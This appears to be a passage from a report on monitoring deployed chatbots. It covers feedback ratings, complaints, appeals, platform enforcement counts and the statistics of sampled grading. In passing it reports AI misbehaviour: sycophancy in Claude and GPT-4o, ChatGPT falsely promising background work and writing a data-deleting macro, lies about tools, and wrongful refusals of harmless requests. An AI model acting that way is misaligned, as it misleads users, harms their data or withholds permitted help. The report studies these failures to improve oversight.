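Thumbs ratings may also miss the most serious failures. In interviews for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), participants readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. When the scenario seemed potentially harmful, some looked for a reporting option or customer support instead, and others expected to tell the chatbot itself. So adding a clear "report harm" button could reduce thumbs-downs and increase complaints even if the model gave the same answers. Ideally, the company would combine reports from all routes, remove duplicates, and record the date of every change to the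 buttons.

### The rising trend in Anthropic's feedback data

One of the most striking findings in Sharma and colleagues' study is hard to interpret because users choose whether to rate a conversation. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for a limited time but keeps rated ones longer. The researchers therefore used rated conversations to look back over about a year, sampling nearly 43,000 a month from October 2024 to October 2025 and about 6,500 from part of November.

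The share of interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, particularly after May 2025. The thumbs-up share also rose, from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, so anyone tracking only the ratings would have seen a steady improvement.

The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so the new models may have contributed to it. But it happened gradually over several months, which suggests that the release can't fully explain it. Anthropic also says that sycophancy, the most common way reality distortion arose in the study, has declined from one generation of Claude to the next.

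A change in topics explains only part of the trend. High-risk topics such as mental health and relationships became more common among rated conversations, while software development became less common. But the rate of disempowerment potential also rose within the high-risk topics taken together.

The users may have changed as well. Signs of vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, increased considerably. Sharma and colleagues think it unlikely that people's lives became so much harder within a year. Users may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started to leave ratings. The definitions of several levels also describe what the user does, so if more people ask Claude to make their decisions, action distortion potential can rise even if Claude treats each request exactly as before.

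Better models make fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people complain about them, and everything else becomes a larger share of the feedback. Suppose users leave 760 thumbs-ups and 240 thumbs-downs in a month, and 40 of the 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering. The next model writes better code, so 95 of the thumbs-downs disappear and those conversations go unrated. The thumbs-up share rises from 76% to 84%, as it did for Claude, and the potentially disempowering share rises from 4.0% to 4.4%, although the number of such conversations is still 40.

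In this example, approval rises by the full amount observed, but the disempowering share rises by only a tenth. For that share to double in this way, the total number of ratings would have to halve. We can't tell from Sharma and colleagues' sample whether the total changed, because they drew the same number of conversations each month. The effect can also occur within a topic. If Claude makes fewer factual mistakes about medicines, people will leave fewer thumbs-downs on health questions, and disempowering conversations will become a larger share of health feedback.

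Sharma and colleagues therefore think the trend probably had several causes. Grading a random sample of ordinary conversations each month, before they expired, would have removed the effect of who chooses to rate, but not the effect of changes in what users ask for or disclose.

### Worsening sentiment as a screening tool

People who never click a feedback button may still show in their messages that something has gone wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then consider whether ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI used only conversations from people whose settings allow this. Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

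The judges found some failures that would be hard to define in advance. In one conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to do work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. In another, it responded to an ambiguous request by writing a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows. The mistake became obvious only when the user ran the code and reported losing all their data. The judges also found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed.

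Suppose that 1% of all conversations contain a violation, that the user's mood worsens in 10%, and that violations are twice as common in those conversations as in the others. The rates are then about 18 per thousand where the mood worsens and 9 per thousand elsewhere. To find 100 violations, a reviewer would have to read about 5,500 conversations in which the mood worsens, compared with 10,000 chosen at random. This is a worthwhile saving, especially for finding new kinds of failure.

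A flag is far too weak to support a judgement about any one conversation, because 98% of flagged conversations contain no violation. The company also can't ignore unflagged conversations, since they contain about 82% of all violations.

The share of conversations with worsening sentiment is also nearly useless as a measure of drift. If violations doubled from 1% to 2% of conversations, and users reacted to them as before, the share would rise only from 10.0% to about 10.1%. An outage or a week of exams could easily change it more. Sentiment can also worsen after a correct refusal and may improve when a model flatters users. Sheahan therefore treats it as a place to start looking, not as a training target. A model trained to keep users cheerful might well become sycophantic, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

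The number of violations found also depends on which model is the judge. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 was better than o3, and o3 better than o1, at finding real problems while avoiding false alarms. Upgrading the judge therefore calls for regrading, as any other change of grader does.

### Waves of complaints

A user complains only if the model fails, the user recognises the failure, and the user bothers to report it. Publicity affects the last two steps. A user who enjoyed a chatbot's compliments for a month may recognise them as flattery only after seeing other people joke about it. Publicity can also cause more failures, because people start testing the model, for example by sending it bad business ideas like the ones in the jokes.

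The date of the conversation is often more useful than the date of the complaint. Suppose complaints about flattery rise from 40 to 400 a week after an update and a news story about it. If 300 of the 400 concern conversations from before the update, the update can't have caused the flattery in those conversations. The complaints may still be genuine, but they point to an old weakness that people have just learned to recognise. It also helps to check how many complaints repeat the example in the story and how many come from people who have never complained before.

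A lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Some of the first signs of trouble with ChatGPT in 2025 came from enthusiastic users. In March, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who thought ChatGPT knew them better than anyone else and was revealing deep truths about the cosmos. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. A system that sorted messages into praise and complaints would probably have classified these emails as praise.

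### From a complaint to a sampled count

A complaint can show that a failure exists, but usually not how common it is. To find out, the company turns the complaint into a definition that a grader can apply, then runs the grader on random samples of conversations from before and after the suspected change. Suppose complaints about excessive praise rise tenfold after an update. If the grader finds excessive praise in 400 of 20,000 conversations before the update and 410 of 20,000 after it, the rise in complaints probably reflects publicity. If it finds 800 after the update, the complaints reflect a real increase in excessive praise.

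| | Sampled rate rises | Sampled rate stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints rise | Users are probably getting more bad answers, and publicity may be adding to the complaints | Publicity, a new button, or a failure that the definition doesn't cover |
| Complaints stay level or fall | Users like the failure, don't notice it, or have stopped reporting it | Neither source gives evidence of a change |

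A user who notices a failure may describe it badly, so people should read some of the complaints before defining the failure. "It got dumber" might refer to wrong answers, shorter answers, or an unexpected refusal, and each of these needs its own count.

OpenAI eventually did such a count for mental health. When the emails arrived in March, its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and the company wasn't yet searching conversations for psychological distress. After releasing GPT-5 in August, it analysed a statistical sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. A similar count in March would have given OpenAI a baseline for judging the April update.

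Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often Claude was sycophantic when users asked for personal guidance, such as whether to take a job. The study took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. About 38,000 of these included a request for personal guidance. An AI grader found sycophancy in 9% of those, or roughly 0.5% of the 639,000. The rate was 25% for guidance on relationships and 38% for spirituality. Sycophancy was also about twice as common when users pushed back against Claude's answers. A company tracking this rate should also record how often users push back, since more argumentative users could raise it even if the model hadn't changed.

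The study also used rated conversations to test newer models. The researchers selected conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, gave the newer models part of each one as if they had written Claude's replies themselves, and graded how they continued. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Which users choose to rate conversations matters less here, because both models face the same ones. But the test deliberately uses difficult cases, so it doesn't measure how often either model is sycophantic in ordinary use.

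## Reading appeals and enforcement counts

In an appeal, a user asks the company to reconsider a ban, a warning or a deleted post, and a reviewer upholds or reverses the decision. Appeals therefore seem like better evidence than thumbs-down clicks or angry emails, because someone else has checked whether the user was right. AI developers now publish counts of bans and appeals. Social media platforms have done so for longer, and their experience shows how easy it is to misread these numbers.

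### Removals and the proactive rate

The simplest enforcement count is the number of posts or accounts a platform removed. According to Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019), the company disabled 1.2 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2018 and 2.19 billion in the next quarter. Facebook attributed the increase to automated attacks that tried to create large numbers of accounts at once. The count doesn't include fake accounts that Facebook missed, so it can't show whether users encountered more fake accounts.

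Suppose users post 10,000 harmful items in a month and the platform removes 60% of them, which leaves 4,000 online. If a better detector raises that share to 90%, removals rise to 9,000 and 1,000 items remain. If users instead post 15,000 items and the detector stays the same, removals also rise to 9,000, but 6,000 items remain.

Platforms also publish a proactive rate, the share of removed content that they found before any user reported it. Facebook's rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook (2021) pointed out that the figure doesn't show what the company misses. If a platform removes 97 bad posts that it found itself and 3 that users reported, its proactive rate is 97%, even if it misses another 900.

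The rate can also jump without any change in the detector. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If a platform normally removes a million posts a month and finds 90% of them itself, catching all that spam would raise the rate to 99% for the month.

### Why platforms began to sample views

To estimate what they miss, platforms began to sample what people see. Facebook takes a random sample of content views, has people label the content, and calls the share that breaks its rules "prevalence". Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. A post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one. The measure includes harmful content that Facebook removed too late, that reviewers wrongly left up, or that nobody detected or reported. A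 uniform sample of chatbot answers works the same way, except that most answers have only one reader.

In 2018 Facebook asked a group of outside academics, the Data Transparency Advisory Group, to check whether its published figures were meaningful. Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale chaired the group, whose members were paid but weren't Facebook employees (Princeton SPIA, 2019). According to Facebook's summary of the findings, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019), the group considered prevalence, removals and the proactive rate reasonable measures, and noted that prevalence resembles the way authorities measure crime.

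Removal counts resemble police records of crime, and prevalence resembles the results of a crime survey. Police records cover only the crimes that police hear about, so the total can rise because victims have become more willing to report. A survey of randomly chosen people also finds crimes that nobody reported to the police.

The group made 15 recommendations, including that Facebook publish how accurate its enforcement is and how often people disagree with its decisions. Facebook responded by adding counts of appealed content and restored content. Meta did not publish a global accuracy figure until December 2025.

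YouTube began tracking a similar measure, the violative view rate, in 2017 and announced it in *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*. In Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate falls from 0.63–0.72% of views at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024.

| Figure | How the platform calculates it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | Posts or accounts it acted on | Everything it missed |
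| Proactive rate | Removals it made before any user report, divided by all removals | Everything it missed |
| Prevalence (Meta) | Share of sampled views that show rule-breaking content | Harm that the rules don't cover |
| Violative view rate (YouTube) | Share of sampled video views that show rule-breaking videos | Spam, and harm that the rules don't cover |
| Precision (Meta) | Share of sampled removals that were correct | Everything it missed |
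| Appeals | Requests to reconsider a decision | Wrong decisions that nobody contests |
| Reversals | Decisions that reviewers changed after an appeal | Wrong decisions that nobody contests or that reviewers uphold |

Prevalence still depends on the rules and on the people who apply them. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that the violative view rate rose slightly when YouTube tightened its online gambling policy in early 2025. That could happen even if viewers saw no more gambling videos than before. The page logs every change to YouTube's counting rules since 2018, and it's a good example for an AI developer's own records.

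### Meta since January 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would remove less content. It would keep searching for illegal content and serious violations but rely more on users' reports for lesser ones. It also raised the thresholds of its automated systems. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), removals, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts then all fell across a range of policy areas, and enforcement mistakes in the United States halved. By the next quarter, those mistakes were down by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

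Meta opened its report by saying that mistakes had halved. Journalists read the same data differently. Engadget's headline was *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, objected that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. A platform that makes a million removals and gets 15% of them wrong makes 150,000 mistakes. If it halves its removals and still gets 15% wrong, its mistakes also halve, to 75,000.

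Precision, the share of removals that were correct, doesn't have this flaw. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes, which implies a precision of 80–90%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). So precision probably improved somewhat, although the 2024 estimate left out large spam attacks and may not cover the same removals as the later figures.

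Precision can rise while more harmful content stays up. A single trend can also have many causes, as Meta's figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook show.

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | Users shared more of it, and Meta was trying to make fewer mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the people who label the samples |
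| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The rate roughly tripled in a year and a half. Part of the increase is real, but the labelling change in 2025 means earlier and later figures aren't directly comparable, and outsiders can't tell how much it affected the rate. To measure that, Meta would have to relabel a sample from before the change under the new procedures.

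A second break may have followed. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next report, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. That may well be right, but a new way of measuring could also have contributed.

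### Reports under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish reports on their moderation, and since July 2025 the reports have had to follow a standard format. The largest platforms also have to send a record of each decision to a public database. In theory, the two sources describe the same actions.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared them for eight large platforms, using all 630 million database records from the second half of 2025. The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative against content that broke its terms.

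| Platform | In the public database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Facebook's counts in the database and in its own report differ by 7%, while YouTube's differ by a factor of more than 150. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that the two counts come from separate teams or procedures, with different interpretations of the rules. If someone took YouTube's count from the database one year and from its report the next, the difference between the sources would look like an enormous change in moderation.

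The largest platforms also have to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Facebook reported a precision of 96% but a recall (another name for sensitivity) of 52%. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' videos and comments and 99.96% for advertisements. The gap is so large that YouTube probably calculated the two figures differently. Still, recall reflects the harmful content that counts of removals and appeals leave out, so even a rough figure is worth asking for.

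### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many banned users appeal, and how often it reverses a ban. These counts first appeared in *Platform Security* (2025) and continue in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), which the company updated in January and July 2026.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per ban | Reversals per appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
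| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while reversals rose 25-fold. There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one may apply. The most obvious is that Anthropic began to ban many more people by mistake.

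Enforcement may have become less precise. In April 2026, Anthropic cut off a company with more than 60 accounts and later restored its access. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that the only apparent explanation was a false positive, probably from an automated system. This kind of mistake would raise the reversal rate, though one case is little evidence about 11.4 million bans.

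The mix of reasons for bans may have changed. Anthropic's early reports mentioned only its Usage Policy, its rules for using Claude. Since January 2026, the reports have also mentioned its terms of service and its list of supported countries. That wording already applied to the figures for late 2025, so it can't by itself explain the jump in 2026. But Anthropic may have enforced the terms and country restrictions more actively. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes wider detection and account closures after companies got around the regional limits through foreign subsidiaries, cloud services and VPNs, which hide a user's location.

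Users whom Anthropic bans by mistake because of their location may find it fairly easy to prove the error. Suppose 3% of appeals against misuse bans succeed, and 20% of appeals against location bans. The overall rate would reach 10.5% once location cases made up 44% of appeals, even if Anthropic decided each type of case as before. Anthropic could check for this composition effect by breaking down its appeal figures by the reason for the ban, but it doesn't publish that breakdown.

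The review process may also have changed. Reviewers might have more time, better information, or new instructions to give people the benefit of the doubt. The definition of an appeal can change too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Meta had too few reviewers to offer an appeal in every case. As Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* explains, users could still register disagreement, but Meta didn't count this as an appeal. YouTube once lowered its count of reinstated videos for one quarter from 31,183 to 26,483 after it found bugs in its reporting system.

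Finally, the mix of people who appeal may change. If Anthropic makes the appeal form easier to find, more of the people it wrongly banned may use it. If Anthropic bans a network of automated accounts, hardly any of their owners may appeal. One appeal might also cover a whole company, depending on how Anthropic counts appeals.

The example below shows how three of these explanations could each produce the observed change. It assumes that Anthropic reverses only wrongful bans. The real figures were 117 reversals per 100,000 bans in late 2025 and 368 in early 2026.

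| What happened | Wrongful bans per 100,000 | Share of those users who appeal | Share of their appeals that succeed | Reversals per 100,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2,000 | 20% | 30% | 120 |
| Enforcement becomes less precise | 6,000 | 20% | 30% | 360 |
| Reviewers recognise more mistakes | 2,000 | 20% | 90% | 360 |
| Wrongly banned users appeal more often | 2,000 | 60% | 30% | 360 |

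The steady rate of about 3,500 appeals per 100,000 bans is slight evidence that the review process changed. Under the other two explanations, appeals from wrongly banned users rise from 400 to 1,200, so appeals from everyone else would have to fall by 800 to keep the total the same. But that could easily have happened, because the people Anthropic banned in 2026 may have been very different from those it banned before.

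The real number of wrongful bans could be much higher or lower than in this example. Anthropic could estimate it by reviewing a random sample of all bans, including those that nobody appealed. Meta reviews removals this way. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label the same item, with a third to settle any disagreement.

### Why bans say little about the model

None of the four explanations involves Claude's values. A ban is a decision about a user, so the reviewer who considers an appeal asks whether that person broke the rules, and may never ask whether Claude answered well. Even if Claude refused every harmful request, Anthropic might still ban the people who kept making them.

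A change in a model's values could affect ban counts indirectly. For example, a model that starts helping with scams may attract scammers, which would eventually lead to more bans. But a wave of fake accounts also leads to more bans, so a company that suspects the model's values have changed should look at the model's answers.

According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company detects violations with classifiers that are themselves Claude models, either specially trained or prompted. An update to one of these classifiers could make enforcement less precise without any change to the Claude that talks to users. This could be mistaken for a change in the model, but it is what the discussion of other signals calls a change in the measuring tool.

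Anthropic's child safety figures show how a count can depend on both the detection method and the unit counted. The company reported 613 pieces of content to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child exploitation reports, in the first half of 2025, and 5,005 in the second. In describing how it finds such material, Anthropic mentioned only hash matching, which compares uploaded files with known images, in the first edition and added classifiers in the second. For the first half of 2026, it published 15,079 "reports" instead of "pieces of content", and 12,614 of them came from hash matching, so new classifiers can't explain most of that figure. More users, more uploads or wider use of hash matching might, and all of these concern what people upload.

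The ban figures for late 2026 will be even harder to compare with earlier ones because Anthropic changed what counts as a violation. In October, it added a rule against repeated, purposeless cruelty toward its models, which it said would lead to bans only in extreme cases (CBS News, *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*). In November, it banned the use of Claude to build networks of fake sites that influence AI answers, and dropped a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*).

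### Nobody appeals a harmful answer they wanted

Appeals can reveal when the company wrongly blocks a user, but not when the model helps someone do harm, because a user who asked for help with a scam and got it has no reason to tell anyone. On a social network, other people can see a harmful post and report it. A conversation with a chatbot is usually private, and the scammer's victim may never learn that a chatbot wrote the message.

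Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 2% are harmful, and one in a hundred wrongly refused users contests the refusal. At first the model refuses 1% of harmless requests and answers 10% of harmful ones. After an update, it refuses 0.5% of harmless requests and answers 50% of harmful ones.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 9,800 | 4,900 |
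| Contested by users | 98 | 49 |
| Harmful requests answered | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Contested by users | 0 | 0 |

The number of contested refusals halves, and fewer people with harmless questions get a refusal, but harmful answers increase fivefold. A company that watched only contested refusals would conclude that the model had improved. Meta saw a similar but far milder pattern in early 2025, when appeals and restored posts fell while the prevalence of violent content and bullying on Facebook rose slightly.

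The bias also works in the other direction, because a model that becomes too strict will produce more appeals. A company that tries to minimise them will therefore tend to make its model more permissive. Training on appeals would have much the same problem as training on thumbs-up ratings.

### Appeals that would be informative

The appeals most relevant to a model's values would be contested refusals, in which a user claims that the model should have answered. Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains how to contest a ban or a warning and how to request a review when Anthropic has paused an organisation's access, but it describes no way to contest a refusal. A user can click thumbs-down, but no reviewer has to decide whether the user is right.

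A company could add a button that lets users contest a refusal. Contested refusals alone would be a poor sample, because they come from unusually persistent or confident people, so the company should also review a random sample of uncontested refusals. Suppose users contest 200 of 10,000 refusals, and reviewers find 120 of the 200 unjustified. Reviewers also find 50 unjustified refusals in a random sample of 500 uncontested ones, which suggests about 980 among all 9,800 uncontested refusals. The total is then about 1,100, or 11% of all refusals, compared with 60% of the contested ones.

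If the company makes the button more prominent, the number of contested refusals may double. But the 11% estimate should stay about the same, because the reviewers also look at refusals from people who never press the button.

Reviewers shouldn't know which model version refused a request or whether the user contested the refusal. They should judge the request using only the information the model had at the time. A user who appeals may explain that they are a nurse or attach proof of their employer. That can be a good reason to help them now, but it doesn't show that the model was wrong to refuse before it had this information. The company should record separately whether the refusal broke its policy and whether it decided to help the user after the appeal.

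To cover harmful answers, the company has to add a random sample of requests that the model answered. As in the refusal table, reviewers label each request before they see the reply. The company can then weight all three groups by their share of the traffic and estimate both wrongful refusals and wrongful answers for each model version.

### What the rules require

Two EU laws matter most here, and neither obliges developers to publish such an estimate. One is the AI Act, whose Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lives. A general chatbot doesn't automatically count as high-risk. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must track serious incidents and report them to the authorities, but a gradual increase in flattery would probably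 not count as one.

The DSA requires companies to publish more, but mainly about how they moderate content and accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published reports for 2025 in the standard format. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists what the law covers: government orders, notices from users, moderation on the company's own initiative, complaints about its decisions, and its use of automated tools. It also warns that changes in products, policies or methods can change the figures from one period to the next.

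Some of OpenAI's counting rules would surprise a reader who saw only the spreadsheet. The company counts warnings to users as suspensions of service. It counts two actions if it removes an item and closes the account. It sorts notices by what the user alleged, even when reviewers found a different violation or none.

Anthropic's report covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA, and the company says the format doesn't always suit a service like this. It says the training that shapes Claude's answers also provides protection outside the law's scope. The enforcement it reports includes blocking web addresses and acting against accounts. A change in how Claude responds to harmful requests might therefore not appear in these figures.

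On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users, far above the threshold of 45 million. For that function, OpenAI now also has to assess and reduce risks, submit to independent audits, give access to data and publish further reports (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The company had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). Anthropic put its own number of EU users well below the threshold for the six months to October 2025, so these additional duties didn't apply to it on that basis.

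Audits and data access could be more useful than the published counts for judging a model, because an auditor can ask for a random sample of conversations. How much OpenAI will have to provide depends on how the Commission supervises it. Trujillo and colleagues note that researchers who have tried to use the DSA's access rules for social media have run into substantial barriers.

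## Deciding how large a change must be before it counts

Suppose a grader finds 30 lies about tools per 100,000 answers in one month and 45 in the next. If the company graded 20,000 answers each month, the grader found 6 lies and then 9, and the difference could easily be luck. If the company graded two million each month, the grader found 600 and then 900, and luck is not a plausible explanation.

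### Sampling noise for rare behaviours

Statisticians measure this kind of luck with the standard error, the typical distance between the rate in a random sample and the rate in all the traffic:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the rate and n is the number of graded answers. A shortcut for rare behaviours is to take the square root of the count, which is about how much chance typically moves it. A count of 100 typically moves by about 10, and a count of 9 by about 3.

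To plan a comparison, the company chooses the smallest change it wants to detect, from p₁ to p₂, and calculates how many answers it has to grade in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The number of answers needed grows with the noise in the two rates and shrinks with the square of the difference between them. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed (the "5% level"). The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size (its "power"). *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, uses the same kind of approximation.

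| Change in the rate per 100,000 answers | Graded answers needed in each period | Incidents expected in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| 300 to 450 | 26,000 | about 80 |
| 30 to 45 | 260,000 | about 80 |
| 5 to 7.5 | 1.6 million | about 80 |
| 30 to 60 | 78,000 | about 24 |
| 30 to 33 | 5.5 million | about 1,650 |

With a perfect grader, detecting a 50% increase in a behaviour takes about 80 incidents in the first period, however rare the behaviour is. For example, distinguishing a rate of 30 incidents per 100,000 answers from a rate of 45 takes about 260,000 answers in each period. If the grader also raises 100 false alarms per 100,000 answers, this rises to about 960,000.

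This arithmetic helps interpret the rates that Williams and colleagues measured at OpenAI, in samples of about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The rates of unsafe help with self-harm represent only about 10 cases for GPT-5.2 and 26 for GPT-5.4, so chance could easily explain the fall in the rate. The rates of lies about tools represent roughly 130 cases and 1,450, which is too large a rise in the rate to be due to chance.

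A model with a true incident rate above zero can also produce a count of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no incidents in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a company that finds no incidents in a million answers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three per million.

### Repeated users and conversations

These formulas assume that answers are independent. But answers to the same person tend to resemble each other, because that person keeps asking similar things, and answers within one conversation resemble each other even more. A sample with many answers from the same users therefore contains less information than an independent sample of the same size.

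The usual correction is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains for texts by the same author:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of answers per user, and ρ measures how similar one user's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different users) to 1 (identical). Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With five answers per user and ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, so 260,000 answers give about as much information as 186,000 independent ones.

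The correction can be much larger. In simulations for *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), standard errors that allowed for clustering were about 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones, depending on how strongly the items in a cluster were related. If the standard error doubles, the company needs four times as many answers to reach the same precision.

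*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites Anthropic's published tests of Claude 2, which found harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. On one of the four, the model went wrong in about half of its repeated attempts. Those attempts are mostly evidence about that one prompt.

Resampling the data by computer is often easier than using the formula. The company repeatedly draws a random set of users, with all of each user's answers, and measures how much the rate varies from draw to draw. Kaplan does the same with test questions, drawing each question together with all its paraphrases.

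Clustering matters most for small segments and for samples of whole conversations. It matters less when a service has hundreds of millions of users and the company grades one answer from each of 700,000 randomly chosen conversations, because few people will appear twice. But in a segment with 300 active users, one determined attacker could supply most of the incidents.

### Variation during one deployment

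Even a perfect correction for clustering leaves the error bars too narrow, because the underlying rate also changes from week to week. Rates in OpenAI's traffic typically varied more within one deployment than between successive ones, though for the largest changes the difference between deployments was greater. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments confound that comparison. Williams and colleagues also excluded GPT-5.4 because the data covered too little of its deployment, so the finding is based on three models.

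Sampling noise probably contributes as well. The GPT-5 sample contained about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or about 14,000 a week if they were spread evenly. At that volume, a behaviour with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear less than once a week on average. A weekly rate based on zero, one or two cases will fluctuate even if the underlying rate stays the same.

The result shows that a moderate difference between two models' rates is weak evidence that the models themselves differ, even when the difference is significant by the formula. It doesn't prove that behaviour under one model is unstable.

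### Weekly cycles and holidays

Some changes in traffic depend on the date and the time of day. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025, excluding business accounts. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends. Questions about religion and philosophy became more common late at night, and conversations about relationships surged on Valentine's Day. In summer, conversations about some school subjects became less common and those about entertainment more common.

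Models should be compared over whole weeks. If a new model launches on a Monday and an analyst compares its first three days with the previous full week, only the old model's figures include a weekend. Holiday figures should be compared with those from the same holiday a year earlier or, if no such data exist, explained in a note on the chart.

Even long samples can differ in this way. OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.2 ran from December 11 to the end of January, which includes Christmas and New Year. Its sample for GPT-5.4 covered two weeks in March.

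### Control charts and limits from the observed spread

Factories have used control charts to deal with week-to-week variation since Walter Shewhart introduced the charts in the 1920s (*Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine*). A control chart plots a measurement over time, with a line at its average and a limit on each side, usually three standard deviations away. Factories treat points inside the limits as ordinary variation and investigate any point outside them.

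The standard chart for a rate takes its standard deviation from the sampling formula above. Mohammed, Panesar and colleagues (2013) explain in *Statistical process control charts for attribute data involving very large sample sizes* that this formula ignores real variation between periods, so with very large samples the limits become so tight that most points fall outside them.

*Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* reproduces 20 weeks of data on emergency departments in England's National Health Service (NHS), with about 280,000 visits a week. On average, 4.7% of patients waited more than four hours. The standard control limits are about 4.6% and 4.8%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them, so a manager who relied on these limits would investigate most weeks.

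The remedy, which the statistician David Laney proposed in 2002, is to measure how much the rate really moves from one week to the next:

1. For each week, subtract the average rate and divide by that week's standard error. This gives the week's distance from the average, in standard errors.
2. Take the difference between each week's result and the previous week's, ignoring the sign, and average these differences.
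3. Divide by 1.128, a constant that converts an average difference into a standard deviation.
4. Multiply the width of the original limits by the result.

If sampling noise were the only source of variation, the result would be close to 1. For the emergency departments it is about 10.6. The new limits are roughly 3.4% and 6.0%, and all 20 weeks fall inside them.

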